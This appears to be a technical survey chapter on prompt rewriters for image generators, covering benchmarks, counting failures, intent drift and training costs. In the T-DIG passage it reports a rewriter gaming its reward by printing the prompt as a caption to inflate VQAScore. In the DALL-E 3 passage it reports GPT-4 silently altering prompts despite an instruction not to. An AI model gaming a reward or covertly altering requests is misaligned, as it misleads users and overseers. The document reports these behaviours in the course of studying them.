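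Vague requests also leave artistic choices open. Zhang and colleagues report that the complete Qwen-Image-PE raised the Qwen-Image-Bench score for creative generation by 16.4 points. The score for aesthetics rose by 10.0 points and the score for agreement with the request by 8.0. Real-world fidelity rose by only 4.2 points and visual quality by 2.9, probably because these depend more on how well the generator draws than on what the prompt specifies.

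### Wording that the generator misreads

In other cases the request is complete, but the generator doesn't follow it properly. FLUX.1-dev gets 18% of GenEval's position prompts right. With rewrites from RePrompt, the rewriter that reasons before it writes, the same frozen generator gets 62% right, so it could evidently already draw many of these scenes.

RePrompt replaces an abstract relation with a scene someone might have photographed, as with the couch below the vase. For "a photo of a dog above a cow", an example from Wu and colleagues, it places the dog in the air over the cow and suggests a high camera angle.

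Other rewriters help with position too, but many of them make counting worse:

| Rewriter for FLUX.1-dev | Position | Counting | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Promptist | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| RePrompt | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

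Improvement in position accounts for about 70% of RePrompt's overall gain. Wu and colleagues also report a 22% improvement in counting, but this is relative to rewriting with the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, which lowered the counting score from 0.75 to 0.63. Compared with using no rewriter, RePrompt raised counting by 0.02. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the position score from 0.22 to 0.59 but lowered counting from 0.62 to 0.60.

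### Things that the generator can't draw reliably

The prompt "seven candles" includes every important detail and is hard to word more plainly. If the generator still draws six or eight, the problem is probably in its weights.

Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, asked 15 generators for images of 1 to 15 objects. Five graduate students counted the objects. A generator passed if at least one of its four images had the right number, so single images were right less often than the published figures. For one to five objects, the generators passed roughly 60% to 80% of the time. For 11 to 15, almost all passed less than 10% of the time.

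Guo and colleagues then tried four ways of rewording the requests, and each lowered the average pass rate:

| Wording | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original ("12 watermelons") | 42% |
| Grid | 34% |
| Multiplication ("3 times 4 watermelons") | 26% |
| Addition | 23% |
| Positions for the objects | 20% |

Across 15 generators and four rewordings, only three of the 60 combinations beat the original wording, none by more than two points. The paper's title still overstates this result. Photo captions rarely use phrases like "3 times 4 watermelons", so the odd phrasing may explain the poor results. Testing four fixed templates also reveals little about how well the best possible prompt would work. Tencent's PromptEnhancer raised counting accuracy by 15 points on its own test, which suggests that wording causes some counting errors.

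Newer generators still often draw the wrong number of objects when a prompt asks for many. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) used prompts asking for 12 to 30 objects and had people count the results. FLUX.2 [klein] drew the requested number in 10 of 80 images (13%), and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so in 4%. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods. Performance fell sharply as the requested number rose, and all nine did poorly above 50 objects.

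Wadhwa and colleagues explain the shortfall as a competition for space. The requested objects share a limited number of regions in which the generator can draw something distinct, and two objects in one region merge. In a simplified version, if n objects land at random in M regions, the average number of pairs that collide is

n(n − 1) / 2M.

With 100 regions, 7 objects give 0.21 collisions on average and 14 objects give 0.91, so doubling the number more than quadruples the collisions.

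Their model predicts fewer collisions if something coordinates where the objects go. A prompt that gives every object a position might do this, but only if the generator can follow the positions. Many of the 2025 generators apparently couldn't, and this rewording was the worst of the four that Guo and colleagues tried.

A poor result with a few wordings doesn't prove that a generator lacks an ability, since a better wording may exist. But if rewording triples the position scores and barely changes the counting scores, the rewriter will probably help more with position errors than with counting errors.

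### Training the rewriter compared with training the weights

In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, Flow-GRPO, which fine-tunes the generator, scores 0.92 on GenEval, and RePrompt scores 0.76. Flow-GRPO's own paper reports 0.95. Flow-GRPO started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scores 0.63, and RePrompt from FLUX.1-dev, which scores 0.66. These starting scores are too close to explain the gap.

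Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev itself, which allows a comparison on the same generator. In their appendix they report the opposite experiment as well, training only a rewriter for each of two other generators, SANA and Stable Diffusion 3. The last column here is the share of the original failures that training removed:

| What was trained | Generator | GenEval before | GenEval after | Failures removed |
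|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter (RePrompt) | FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.76 | 29% |
| Rewriter (Wang and colleagues) | SANA | 0.62 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Rewriter (Wang and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Weights (Flow-GRPO) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.92 | 78% |
| Weights (Wang and colleagues) | FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.93 | 79% |

Fine-tuning clearly works better than rewriting prompts, but the comparison with RePrompt probably overstates the gap. Unlike the fine-tuned generators, RePrompt wasn't trained on GenEval's scoring. Its reinforcement learning also used about 12,000 images (1,000 prompts, four images each, three passes), compared with about 400,000 for the fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev.

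The Stable Diffusion 3 result is the best evidence here that rewriting prompts can greatly improve a frozen generator's output. Rewording by an untrained language model raised its GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.63, and a trained rewriter with only 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.83. Wang and colleagues call the gains from training only the rewriter modest, citing RePrompt, but their own appendix reports a gain two and a half times as large as RePrompt's. They give few details of that experiment, and the rewriter was probably trained on GenEval's scoring, so users might notice less improvement than the score suggests.

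The fine-tuned generators may also be producing plain scenes that suit the object detector, like those Hong and colleagues got from Janus-Pro, which would explain some of the difference between 0.83 and 0.93.

The scores for separate skills show where RePrompt falls short:

| GenEval task | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-dev with RePrompt | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
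| Two objects, each with its own colour | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

A rewriter can add little to a prompt such as "a red cup and a green chair", because the prompt already assigns each colour to its object. FLUX.1-dev still gets more than half of such prompts wrong. The cause seems to be the generator's inability to keep the colours apart rather than a lack of information in the prompt, although the comparison is rough because the starting generators differ.

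### Information matters more than length

A developer training a rewriter has to decide how much the rewriter should write. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training four copies of a 9-billion-parameter rewriter on 50,000 examples each. The copies differed only in the level of detail in the captions they imitated.

To measure the information in the resulting prompts, they used grounded perplexity gain, or GPG. A vision-language model reads a prompt twice, once with the picture and once without, and GPG measures how much easier the text becomes to predict when the model can see the picture:

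GPG = Σ [ log p(token | image, earlier text) − log p(token | earlier text) ].

If the model gives the word "seven" a probability of 0.1 without the picture and 0.8 with it, that word adds log 8, or about 2.1. "Beautiful" adds almost nothing, because it could describe nearly any picture.

| Prompt given to the frozen generator | Average GPG | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, least detail | 14.4 | 44.65 |
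| Rewrite, some detail | 41.2 | 51.36 |
| User prompt, unaltered | – | 54.36 |
| Rewrite, more detail | 87.3 | 55.39 |
| Rewrite, most detail | 170.4 | 57.31 |

The two rewriters that gave less detail did worse than no rewriter, probably because the rewrite replaces the user's text and a short summary can lose details the user supplied. The most detailed rewrites scored 12.66 points higher than the least detailed, a bigger difference than Zhang and colleagues got from more training data or a larger model.

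In the ByteDance study *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that making a prompt longer doesn't by itself improve the image. They gave five open generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, increasingly long prose captions. Every generator produced worse images with the longest captions than with the shortest. The longer captions mostly elaborated on the same objects and relations instead of adding new facts about the picture.

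Chen and colleagues developed a structured prompt, a form with named fields. Some fields describe the whole scene, such as its lighting and camera angle. Each object has its own entry with its appearance, actions, depth and the coordinates of a box around it. Other fields describe how the objects relate to each other.

They then trained 15 copies of the generator BAGEL on the same images, each with a different style or richness of caption. The final training loss, which measures how badly the generator predicts the velocity, fell almost exactly in line with GPG:

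loss ≈ 0.4549 − 0.0000845 · GPG (correlation −0.984).

These are four of the 15 runs:

| Training captions | Average GPG | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, shortest | 106.3 | 0.4452 |
| Prose, longest | 112.5 | 0.4454 |
| Structured, fewest fields | 111.6 | 0.4466 |
| Structured, all fields | 210.5 | 0.4370 |

With the fewest fields, structured captions contained about as much information as prose and gave a slightly higher loss, so the structure itself doesn't seem to help. The advantage comes from adding fields, because each one requires another fact and so makes a longer prompt more informative.

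The benefit of structured prompts depends partly on training the generator to use them. Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen-Image and its rewriter twice on the same images, once with prose prompts and once with structured ones. The prose version scored 56.2 on GenEval 2 and the structured version 72.5. This large gain comes from changing the generator's weights as well as the prompts, so it doesn't show that an ordinary frozen generator, which learned from prose, would do better with structured prompts full of coordinates.

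On a single generator trained on both prose and structured prompts, the difference almost disappeared. A judge model scored images from GPT-5.5's prose rewrites 8.75 out of 10 for agreement with the request and 6.91 for structure, or how well the scene fits together. Images from its structured rewrites scored 8.91 and 6.84.

### Finding the better prompt

Larger language models are better at rewriting prompts. When Zhang and colleagues trained rewriters of five sizes on the same 50,000 examples, the score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose from 49.56 with 2 billion parameters to 59.86 with 397 billion. The smallest rewriter's prompts produced worse images than the original prompts, which scored 54.36. Adding training data helped less. Increasing it from 12,500 examples to 100,000 raised the 9-billion-parameter rewriter's score from 55.87 to 57.61, and the last doubling added only 0.30 points.

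Chen and colleagues found the same pattern without training the rewriter. They kept one generator fixed and had Qwen3.5 models of six sizes fill in the structured prompts, with reasoning switched on. On GenEval++, a test of how accurately generators combine objects, the score rose from 46.4% with the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 86.8% with the largest (397 billion). Since the generator stayed the same, poor prompts must have caused many of the failures with the smallest model.

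They also let the rewriter learn from its mistakes on each request. After the generator made a picture, Gemini compared it with the request and listed any faults, and the rewriter revised the prompt. The process stopped when a picture passed or the rounds ran out. A separate model, GPT-5.4, scored the final pictures for structure:

| Maximum rounds | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|
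| 1 | 4.86 | 7.60 |
| 2 | 5.39 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 6.03 | 8.21 |
| 8 | 6.11 | 8.26 |

Training was worth more than feedback. Even with eight rounds, the untrained rewriter didn't catch up with the trained one's first attempt.

The gains nearly stop after four rounds, but the rewriter may not have reached the limit set by the best prompt. Most searches ended because the picture passed Gemini's check, which required only 6 out of 10. The trained rewriter used 2.31 rounds on average even when it could use eight.

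## Intent drift: when the rewrite asks for something else

A rewriter can raise its score by requesting a different picture from the one the user wanted, which the third premise of the case for rewriting rules out. Intent drift occurs when a rewrite changes the user's request in a way the user would not accept. Two people can type the same words and get the same rewrite, but it may be drift for only one of them because they would accept different changes.

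### Four ways to change a request

Let D(p) be all the pictures that fit a prompt p, and let A be the pictures that a particular user would accept. A useful rewrite y narrows the user prompt x to a smaller range of pictures, all of them still inside A. Suppose someone types "a cartoon of two red boats" and has a peaceful scene in mind:

| Change | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Useful elaboration | "a cartoon of two red boats on a calm lake" | D(y) lies inside A |
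| Contradicted requirement | "a photograph of two red boats" | D(y) and D(x) don't overlap |
| Dropped requirement | "a cartoon of two boats" | Part of D(y) lies outside D(x) |
| Unwanted addition | "a cartoon of two red boats in a sea battle" | D(y) lies inside D(x) but outside A |

Dropping a requirement leaves it to chance, since the generator may still paint the boats red. Contradicting it removes even that chance.

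The fourth kind of drift appears only across many requests. A rewriter that adds a golden sunset to every outdoor scene may please most users, but those who wanted fog or midday sun keep getting sunsets.

A model can also introduce drift when it rewrites a prompt to fix a mistake in a picture, even if the fix works. Li and colleagues separate the correction from this "rewrite drift".

### An audit of rewrites

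*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often several methods drift. Its own method, RATTPO, trains nothing. For each request, a general language model writes eight paraphrases, a frozen generator makes images from them, and a scorer rates the images. The language model then compares the best and worst prompts, guesses four things the scorer might favour, and uses those guesses to write eight more prompts. After 20 rounds, the program returns the prompt with the highest score.

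For the audit, a different language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read each user prompt beside its final rewrite, without knowing which method had produced it. It looked for changes to five elements: style, entities (such as people and objects), attributes, counts and relations. These are the results for 64 difficult prompts, where the reward was DSG, a scorer that asks yes-or-no questions about whether the image contains what the user requested:

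| Method | Style | Entities | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 15.6% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Promptist | 7.8% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Best of 160 paraphrases | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RATTPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On 64 prompts of about five words each, every figure for Promptist and PAG was 6.3% or lower, probably because such short prompts have few details to lose.

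One of the difficult prompts asked for an oil painting, in the style of Van Gogh, of a raccoon in formal clothes with a top hat, a cane and a garbage bag. Promptist's rewrite kept the clothes, hat, cane and Van Gogh, but left out the garbage bag. Promptist usually copies the user's words and adds tags, but it evidently drops some of those words when the prompt is long.

The audit doesn't show that training a rewriter causes more drift than searching for a prompt. Promptist and PAG both use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, while RATTPO used GPT-5.6 Luna. A trained rewriter built on a modern language model might do as well as RATTPO.

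Several features of the audit also make the rates look low. The judge could answer "not applicable", which Kim and colleagues counted as no drift. PAG's 10.9% drift rate for counts is 7 prompts out of 64, but if only half of the prompts specified a number, the rate among those would be 22%. With only 64 prompts, even a true drift rate of 4.5% would produce no cases about one time in 20.

The judge's instructions are also inconsistent about dropped requirements. The definitions count a removed object as drift, but the final rule allows a "yes" only when a rewrite contradicts a requirement or changes it into an incompatible one. A judge could therefore count the missing garbage bag as drift or not. The definition of relation drift allows omissions. OPRO, another search method in the comparison, put the bag beside the raccoon although the user had asked for the raccoon to hold it, yet the judge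 found no relation drift in any of OPRO's rewrites.

### Whether compatible additions should count

Under these instructions, additions compatible with the user prompt never count as drift. For example, RATTPO turned "A car drives on a road" into a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages, and the judge found nothing wrong with it.

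There is a good case for this rule. The car must have some colour and the road must run through some landscape, so the generator will fill in these details if the rewrite doesn't. A judge can't determine from six words which landscapes the user would refuse, and having it guess would mostly measure the judge's own preferences.

A detailed rewrite removes possibilities that the original prompt left open. Someone who imagined a city street at night had some chance of getting one from "A car drives on a road", but has almost none once the rewriter adds lavender to the scene. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an image generator with its own rewriter, criticises rewriters whose long outputs contain redundant or invented details that drift from the user's intent.

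The rule also suits RATTPO particularly well, because RATTPO instructs the language model to fill in details of the picture that the user left unspecified while staying faithful to the original meaning. A score of zero shows that the model followed these instructions, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted an added detail such as lavender.

An automatic audit probably has to use the narrow rule, because only the user can tell which additions are unwanted. Its result is then a lower bound on drift.

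### Hard cases

Promptist rewrote "The roof is wet from the rain" by adding "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration", among other tags. Under the rubric used by Kim and colleagues, this wouldn't count as style drift, because the user didn't specify a style. The additions may be welcome to someone who wants a picture for a fantasy novel, but they spoil the picture for someone who wants to illustrate an article about leaking roofs.

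The sentence reads like a description of a photograph, so a painting seems the worse guess. Adding "photograph" would also exclude paintings, but the main difference is that it would probably give fewer people the wrong kind of image. If most people who type this sentence want a photograph, Promptist's rewrite is intent drift for most of them.

Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) describe a rewriter called T-DIG and the requests people made while trying it. One participant asked for a block of cheese singing to a pizza base that "only has tomato sauce on it and nothing else". A rewriter that added basil would contradict this request. If the same person had typed "a pizza base with tomato sauce", basil would fit the prompt but be just as unwelcome. Someone who wants a plain picture may therefore have to say so, and people new to image generators are unlikely to know this.

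The vague prompt "surreal imagination" names no subject, so someone or something has to invent one. The rewriter in *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (Datta, Ku and colleagues, 2024) suggested a person who is holding a plate of fried food and seems to be hallucinating. The user didn't ask for fried food, but any picture would contain something they didn't ask for. A single addition is therefore hard to call drift here, and it matters more whether the user can see other interpretations.

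*Maestro* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the generated images. Its developers found that the language model sometimes treated a fantastical request as illogical and made it realistic, contradicting the user. Repeated revision makes this worse because each version builds on the last. If every revision had a 5% chance of losing a requirement, eight revisions would lose at least one about 34% of the time. *Maestro* therefore includes a step that checks new prompts against the original request.

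The rewriter in *Boogu-Image-0.1* can also remove unsafe content from a prompt before the generator receives it. This is drift by the definition above, though it is deliberate. Preventing the unsafe picture may well be right, but a user who gets an altered picture without explanation can't tell whether the change was a safety decision or a mistake. An open refusal would make the reason clear.

### How drift escapes the reward

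Promptist's reward compares the image with the user's original prompt, because comparing it with the rewrite would hide any drift. Even so, the reward can miss a change of medium. A painting and a photograph can both show a roof wet from the rain, so both can get a high relevance score.

An average can also hide serious losses. Kim and colleagues used DSG, which compares the image with the user prompt, to choose the best of 16 rewrites from PAG. The average score rose from 0.475 for the unaltered prompts to 0.508, even though PAG had changed an entity in 37.5% of the rewrites. Improvements on some prompts more than made up for losses on others, including some where objects the user had asked for disappeared.

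T-DIG gives a clearer view of what each part of a reward prevents. The user names something that should vary, such as the breed of a dog, and the rewriter produces several prompts that differ in that respect. A frozen generator makes one picture from each. The main reward is for variation among the pictures, so the rewriter has an obvious incentive to ignore the rest of the request. Khanuja and colleagues added penalties one at a time, using the generator FLUX.2 [klein]:

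| Reward for T-DIG | Variation | Agreement with user prompt | HPSv3 | Words per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Variation only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| + penalty for lost agreement | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
| + penalty for length | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| + penalty for lower HPSv3 | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

When variation was the only reward, the images stopped following the user's prompt. Penalising drops in agreement with that prompt, measured by VQAScore, almost completely fixed this. But the rewrites grew to 123 words and introduced changes the user hadn't requested. These additions barely affected VQAScore, because it measures whether the image shows what the user asked for.

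After the length penalty shortened the rewrites, the rewriter learned another way to raise VQAScore without making the picture more faithful. It added instructions to print the user's prompt as a caption inside the picture. The preference model HPSv3 gave such pictures low scores, so the last penalty discouraged them.

Hao and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with length while training Promptist. Very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the user had typed only a short label. This was one reason they varied the length limit during training.

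### Penalties and checks during training

T-DIG's penalty for lost agreement is more precise than a single threshold for all prompts. The program first makes images from the unaltered prompt and calculates their average VQAScore, τ. For K images made from the rewrites, the penalty is

(1/K) · Σ max(0, τ − scoreᵢ).

Suppose τ is 0.80 and the four new images score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The last two fall short of τ by 0.10 and 0.20, and the first image's higher score doesn't offset this. The average shortfall across all four images is therefore 0.075. Khanuja and colleagues multiply this by 2, so the reward falls by 0.15.

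Because τ depends on the prompt, a difficult request doesn't incur a penalty before the rewriter has changed anything. But τ is low when the generator usually misses a requirement, so if the generator almost never draws the garbage bag, the rewriter can drop the bag from the prompt with little loss of reward.

A KL penalty gives much weaker protection against intent drift, because it keeps the rewriter close to a reference model that may already drift. Promptist's imitation stage, for example, had already lowered relevance. T-DIG used no KL penalty and lost little agreement with the user prompt.

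Developers can also check intent when they choose the training examples. In *Seeing is Believing* (2026), when a picture contains a mistake, a model revises the rewrite and the generator makes a new picture. A judge compares both pictures with the user's prompt. It accepts the revision only if the new picture corrects the mistake, keeps the user's constraints and introduces no new errors. The accepted revision and the faulty rewrite form a pair for preference training. This check should remove many contradictions and omissions, but the judge has only the user's prompt to compare against, so it can't recognise most unwanted additions.

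### One default for many users

Always adding the most popular style can be the best choice for each single picture and still never give a minority of people what they want. Suppose that 70% of the people who type "a house by a lake" want a photograph and 30% want a painting. A rewriter that always adds "photograph" satisfies 70% of them, while one that chooses at random in the same proportions satisfies only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A reward for single pictures therefore favours always adding "photograph". Showing each person one photograph and one painting would satisfy everybody.

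Promptist's stock endings are a default of this kind. When Yun and colleagues trained the same method with ImageReward instead of its original reward, the variety among 16 rewrites of a prompt fell from 0.14 after imitation alone to 0.02. The rewrites became more alike even without the aesthetic score that had favoured digital art.

Kim and colleagues tested how far a good rewrite depends on the person. They used ViPer, a model that predicts whether someone will prefer an image from eight earlier choices between pairs of images. For each of ten people, RATTPO searched for the rewrites of ten prompts that ViPer scored highest. The predicted preference rose by 0.197 for that person and by 0.021 for the other nine. People might notice a smaller difference, because RATTPO was optimizing ViPer's predictions rather than their actual preferences. But the gap suggests that most of the benefit came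 from matching one person's taste, which a default shared by everyone can't do.

Datta and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that a rewriter should return a set of prompts. Methods such as Promptist are based on the assumption that each request has one ideal prompt, but the ideal picture also depends on things the user hasn't said. Datta and colleagues also pointed out that a lack of variety can reinforce social biases, as when a generator draws every doctor as a man.

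Datta and colleagues built training data by working backwards from 120,000 attractive images. One model described each image and added suitable style words, and another shortened the description into requests that a user might type. A language model with a billion parameters learned to turn these requests back into detailed prompts. It then wrote new prompts for the image generator Imagen, and the researchers trained it further on the prompts whose images matched both the request and the rewrite closely enough. The first match limits drift, and the second favours prompts that Imagen can draw.

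Human raters found the images made from rewritten prompts more attractive, more varied and better matched to the request than several images made from the original text. But variety can also cause drift. Datta and colleagues show four rewrites of "jack o lantern designs", and one of them describes photographs of lanterns shaped like animals, with no mention of a pumpkin or a jack-o'-lantern.

They also trained a version of the rewriter that accepts one of eight codes in front of the request. One code makes the rewriter add only a style, such as "pixel art" for a robot fighting a dinosaur. Another, for abstract ideas, turns "hope" into a tunnel with a light at the far end. The codes let a user or app designer choose what kind of addition the rewriter makes.

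### Letting users say what should vary

People who look at the same pictures often want different changes. Khanuja and colleagues showed participants images for "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people doing different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. T-DIG accepts such requests in ordinary language and instructs the rewriter to keep everything the original prompt specifies.

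To measure variation in the requested respect, the program uses TPIPS, a model that represents each image as a vector reflecting only the aspect named in the text. It then calculates the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct images in a set of K. The reward for variation is

(Vendi score − 1) / (K − 1).

Four identical images have a Vendi score of 1 and get a reward of 0. Four completely different images have a score of 4 and get a reward of 1. If the set is two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs are completely different from each other, the score is 2 and the reward is 1/3.

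Across four generators, T-DIG increased the requested variation to an average of 2.3 times its original level on 405 requests, while agreement with the user prompt fell by less than 2%. The requests came from 58 people who used their own prompts. They rated the pictures 3.95 out of 5 for variety and 4.09 for how well they matched the prompt, and 89% of them found asking for variations more useful than accepting the generator's ordinary output.

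A separate group of raters compared T-DIG's sets of pictures with those from other methods. The results differed between generators:

| T-DIG compared with | More varied and at least as faithful |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57–83% of comparisons |
| The same rewriter without training | 48–58% of comparisons |

The remaining comparisons include ties and split votes as well as losses. On a ten-point scale for variety, T-DIG averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, the untrained rewriter between 5.6 and 6.9, and ordinary sampling between 2.4 and 3.9. Asking an untrained language model for the right kind of variation therefore gives much of the gain in variety.

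The first group gives especially useful evidence of drift because its members judged pictures made from their own requests. One complained that stronger variation had lost the instruction to place an alien on a cloud. Another said that the hair colour had changed, although it was "a crucial part of the prompt". Such failures can occur even when average agreement falls only slightly. If 5% of the images lost a quarter of their score and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 1.25%.

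Some participants also wanted things they hadn't written. One asked for different animals and was disappointed that they had similar sizes and poses. That person thought the request implied that sizes and poses would differ too, so a literal reading wasn't enough.

More variety doesn't always help people reach a picture they want. *Expandora* (2025) tested another design-exploration system with eight people. Their prompts became more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.67 to 0.48, but there was no difference on a standard questionnaire about support for creativity. Seven of the eight preferred Expandora for exploring different ideas, but only five preferred it for creative work overall. They explained that they also needed help narrowing the ideas down. Similarly, the feature T-DIG's users requested most was the ability to pick one picture and vary only that.

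### Hidden rewriting in a deployed product

The best evidence on drift in a commercial service comes from Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible and offered a bonus to the best fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 participants, each of whom wrote at least ten prompts for one of three systems. One group used DALL-E 2. Another used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4 by default rewrote every prompt before the generator received it. The third also used DALL-E 3, but with a hidden instruction to GPT-4 not to change the prompt. Participants didn't know that GPT-4 might rewrite their prompts.

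The researchers made ten images from each prompt and used CLIP to measure their similarity to the target:

| System | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 with rewriting | 0.0069 |
| DALL-E 3 with rewriting suppressed | 0.0164 |

Rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the better generator (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewrites and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

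The task was a severe test of rewriting because participants had an exact picture in front of them, so almost any invented detail was a mistake. Most people who type "a house by a lake" have a much looser idea and may welcome some help. The differences were also small, and even the larger gain was only 0.19 standard deviations. GPT-4 was following general instructions, without any training on the images, so a rewriter trained with penalties for drift might do less damage.

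Still, hidden rewriting makes it harder for people to learn how to prompt the model, a problem that ordinary comparisons of pictures miss. In the experiment, when prompts weren't rewritten, about half of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 came from people adapting their prompts to it. They wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those for DALL-E 2 and often refined an earlier attempt. Hidden rewriting obscures the effect of such changes. If a user changes one word and the picture changes, the new word may be the cause, or GPT-4 may have added different details this time.

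Jahani and colleagues could not reliably turn the rewriting off. GPT-4 still changed some prompts despite their hidden instruction, so the true loss from rewriting may be higher than 58%. A developer with a separate rewriter can let users turn it off and send their prompts straight to the generator. But some users would then get worse pictures, because a generator trained on long captions often does badly with short prompts.

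A less drastic option is to involve the user before the generator starts. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asks questions about the picture the user has in mind and turns the answers into a prompt, so some details come from the user instead of the rewriter's guesses. Letting the user edit the rewrite would take less of their time. The person with the wet roof could delete "digital painting" and keep "sharp focus".

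## Cost, access and reuse with other generators

The fourth premise of the case for rewriting is that it costs less than fine-tuning the generator for a similar gain. Four costs matter here, and they don't all favour the same choice:

| Cost | Training a rewriter | Fine-tuning the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Images and scores during training | Yes | Yes |
| Memory and gradients | For the language model | For the generator |
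| Extra work on each request | A language-model call | None |
| Switching to a new generator | Reuse or retrain the rewriter | Fine-tune again |

### Images and scores during training

A rewriter's reward depends on the finished image. Changing one word of the prompt can change the whole image, so the program has to generate a complete image for every rollout, even when the generator is frozen.

These are the reported figures for reinforcement learning, with dashes where the papers give none:

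| System | Model in training | GPUs | Time | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 0.1-billion rewriter | 32 V100 | 60 hours | 2–9 million (estimate) |
| RePrompt | 3-billion rewriter | 8 A100 | about 6 hours | 12,000 |
| POET | rewriters up to 72 billion | 64 H100 | – | up to 300,000 |
| Qwen-Image-PE | 9- and 397-billion rewriters | – | – | – |
| PromptRL | 3-billion rewriter and 12-billion generator | 8 H100 | – | 50,000–500,000 |

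The POET figures come from an earlier version of the POET paper, *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025). RePrompt's six hours cover its whole training. The Promptist estimate assumes 12,000 training steps, with 256 rewrites per step and three images per rewrite. That comes to 9.2 million images, or 2.3 million if the program used each batch for four steps.

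Promptist's reinforcement learning took 1,920 GPU-hours, and RePrompt's training took about 48. RePrompt used a much larger generator, so its training was most likely shorter because it made far fewer images. But GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing these projects, because an hour on an NVIDIA H100 does much more work than an hour on the older A100 or the still older V100. Image sizes also differed, with RePrompt training on images of 512 × 512 pixels and POET mostly on images with four times as many pixels.

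Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, the same generator RePrompt used, with about 33 times as many images, and scored much higher on GenEval. The comparison is rough and doesn't show how much a rewriter would gain from the same number of images.

Scoring images can take more compute than generating them. With five candidates per prompt, POET's 72-billion-parameter judge makes 60 decisions per prompt, or 12 per image. Over 60,000 prompts, that is 3.6 million decisions. Fine-tuning a generator with the same judge would also require this scoring, so the compute it takes depends on the reward and not on which model is being trained.

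Developers can avoid most of the training compute by stopping after imitation. Promptist's imitation stage took only 12 GPU-hours, and imitation produced more than 90% of Qwen-Image-PE's total gain.

### Why the generator needs no gradients

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Calculating gradients requires a backward pass through the network, which takes extra time and memory. Training a rewriter requires this pass only through the rewriter, not the image generator.

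If r(y) is the average reward of images from the rewrite y, the rewriter's average reward is

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(y),

and its gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(y) · ∇log π(y|x).

The generator affects this formula only through the number r(y). Only π, the rewriter's probability, depends on the weights in training.

Suppose a rewriter has a single weight θ and chooses between two rewrites. It picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and B otherwise. A gets a reward of 0.8 and B gets 0.3. The gradient of log p is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. At p = 0.5, a rollout with A therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one with B contributes 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. The average is 0.125, so training raises θ and makes A more likely. This calculation uses only the rewards and the rewriter's own probabilities, so it doesn't require access to the generator's internals.

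Flow-GRPO uses a similar formula for the generator, but with the probabilities of the denoising steps. Training therefore requires a backward pass through the generator for each step being trained. Wang and colleagues reduced this work in image-editing experiments by cutting each rollout to eight steps and using random sampling, which reinforcement learning needs, in only the first four, because an image's structure mostly settles early.

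Training also takes more memory than ordinary use. Assume two bytes per parameter for the weights, two for the gradients and eight for the running averages kept by Adam, a common training algorithm. Leaving out the intermediate results that the network must also store, the requirements are:

| Model | Frozen | In training |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion rewriter | 6 GB | 36 GB |
| 12-billion generator (FLUX.1-dev) | 24 GB | 144 GB |
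| 70-billion rewriter | 140 GB | 840 GB |

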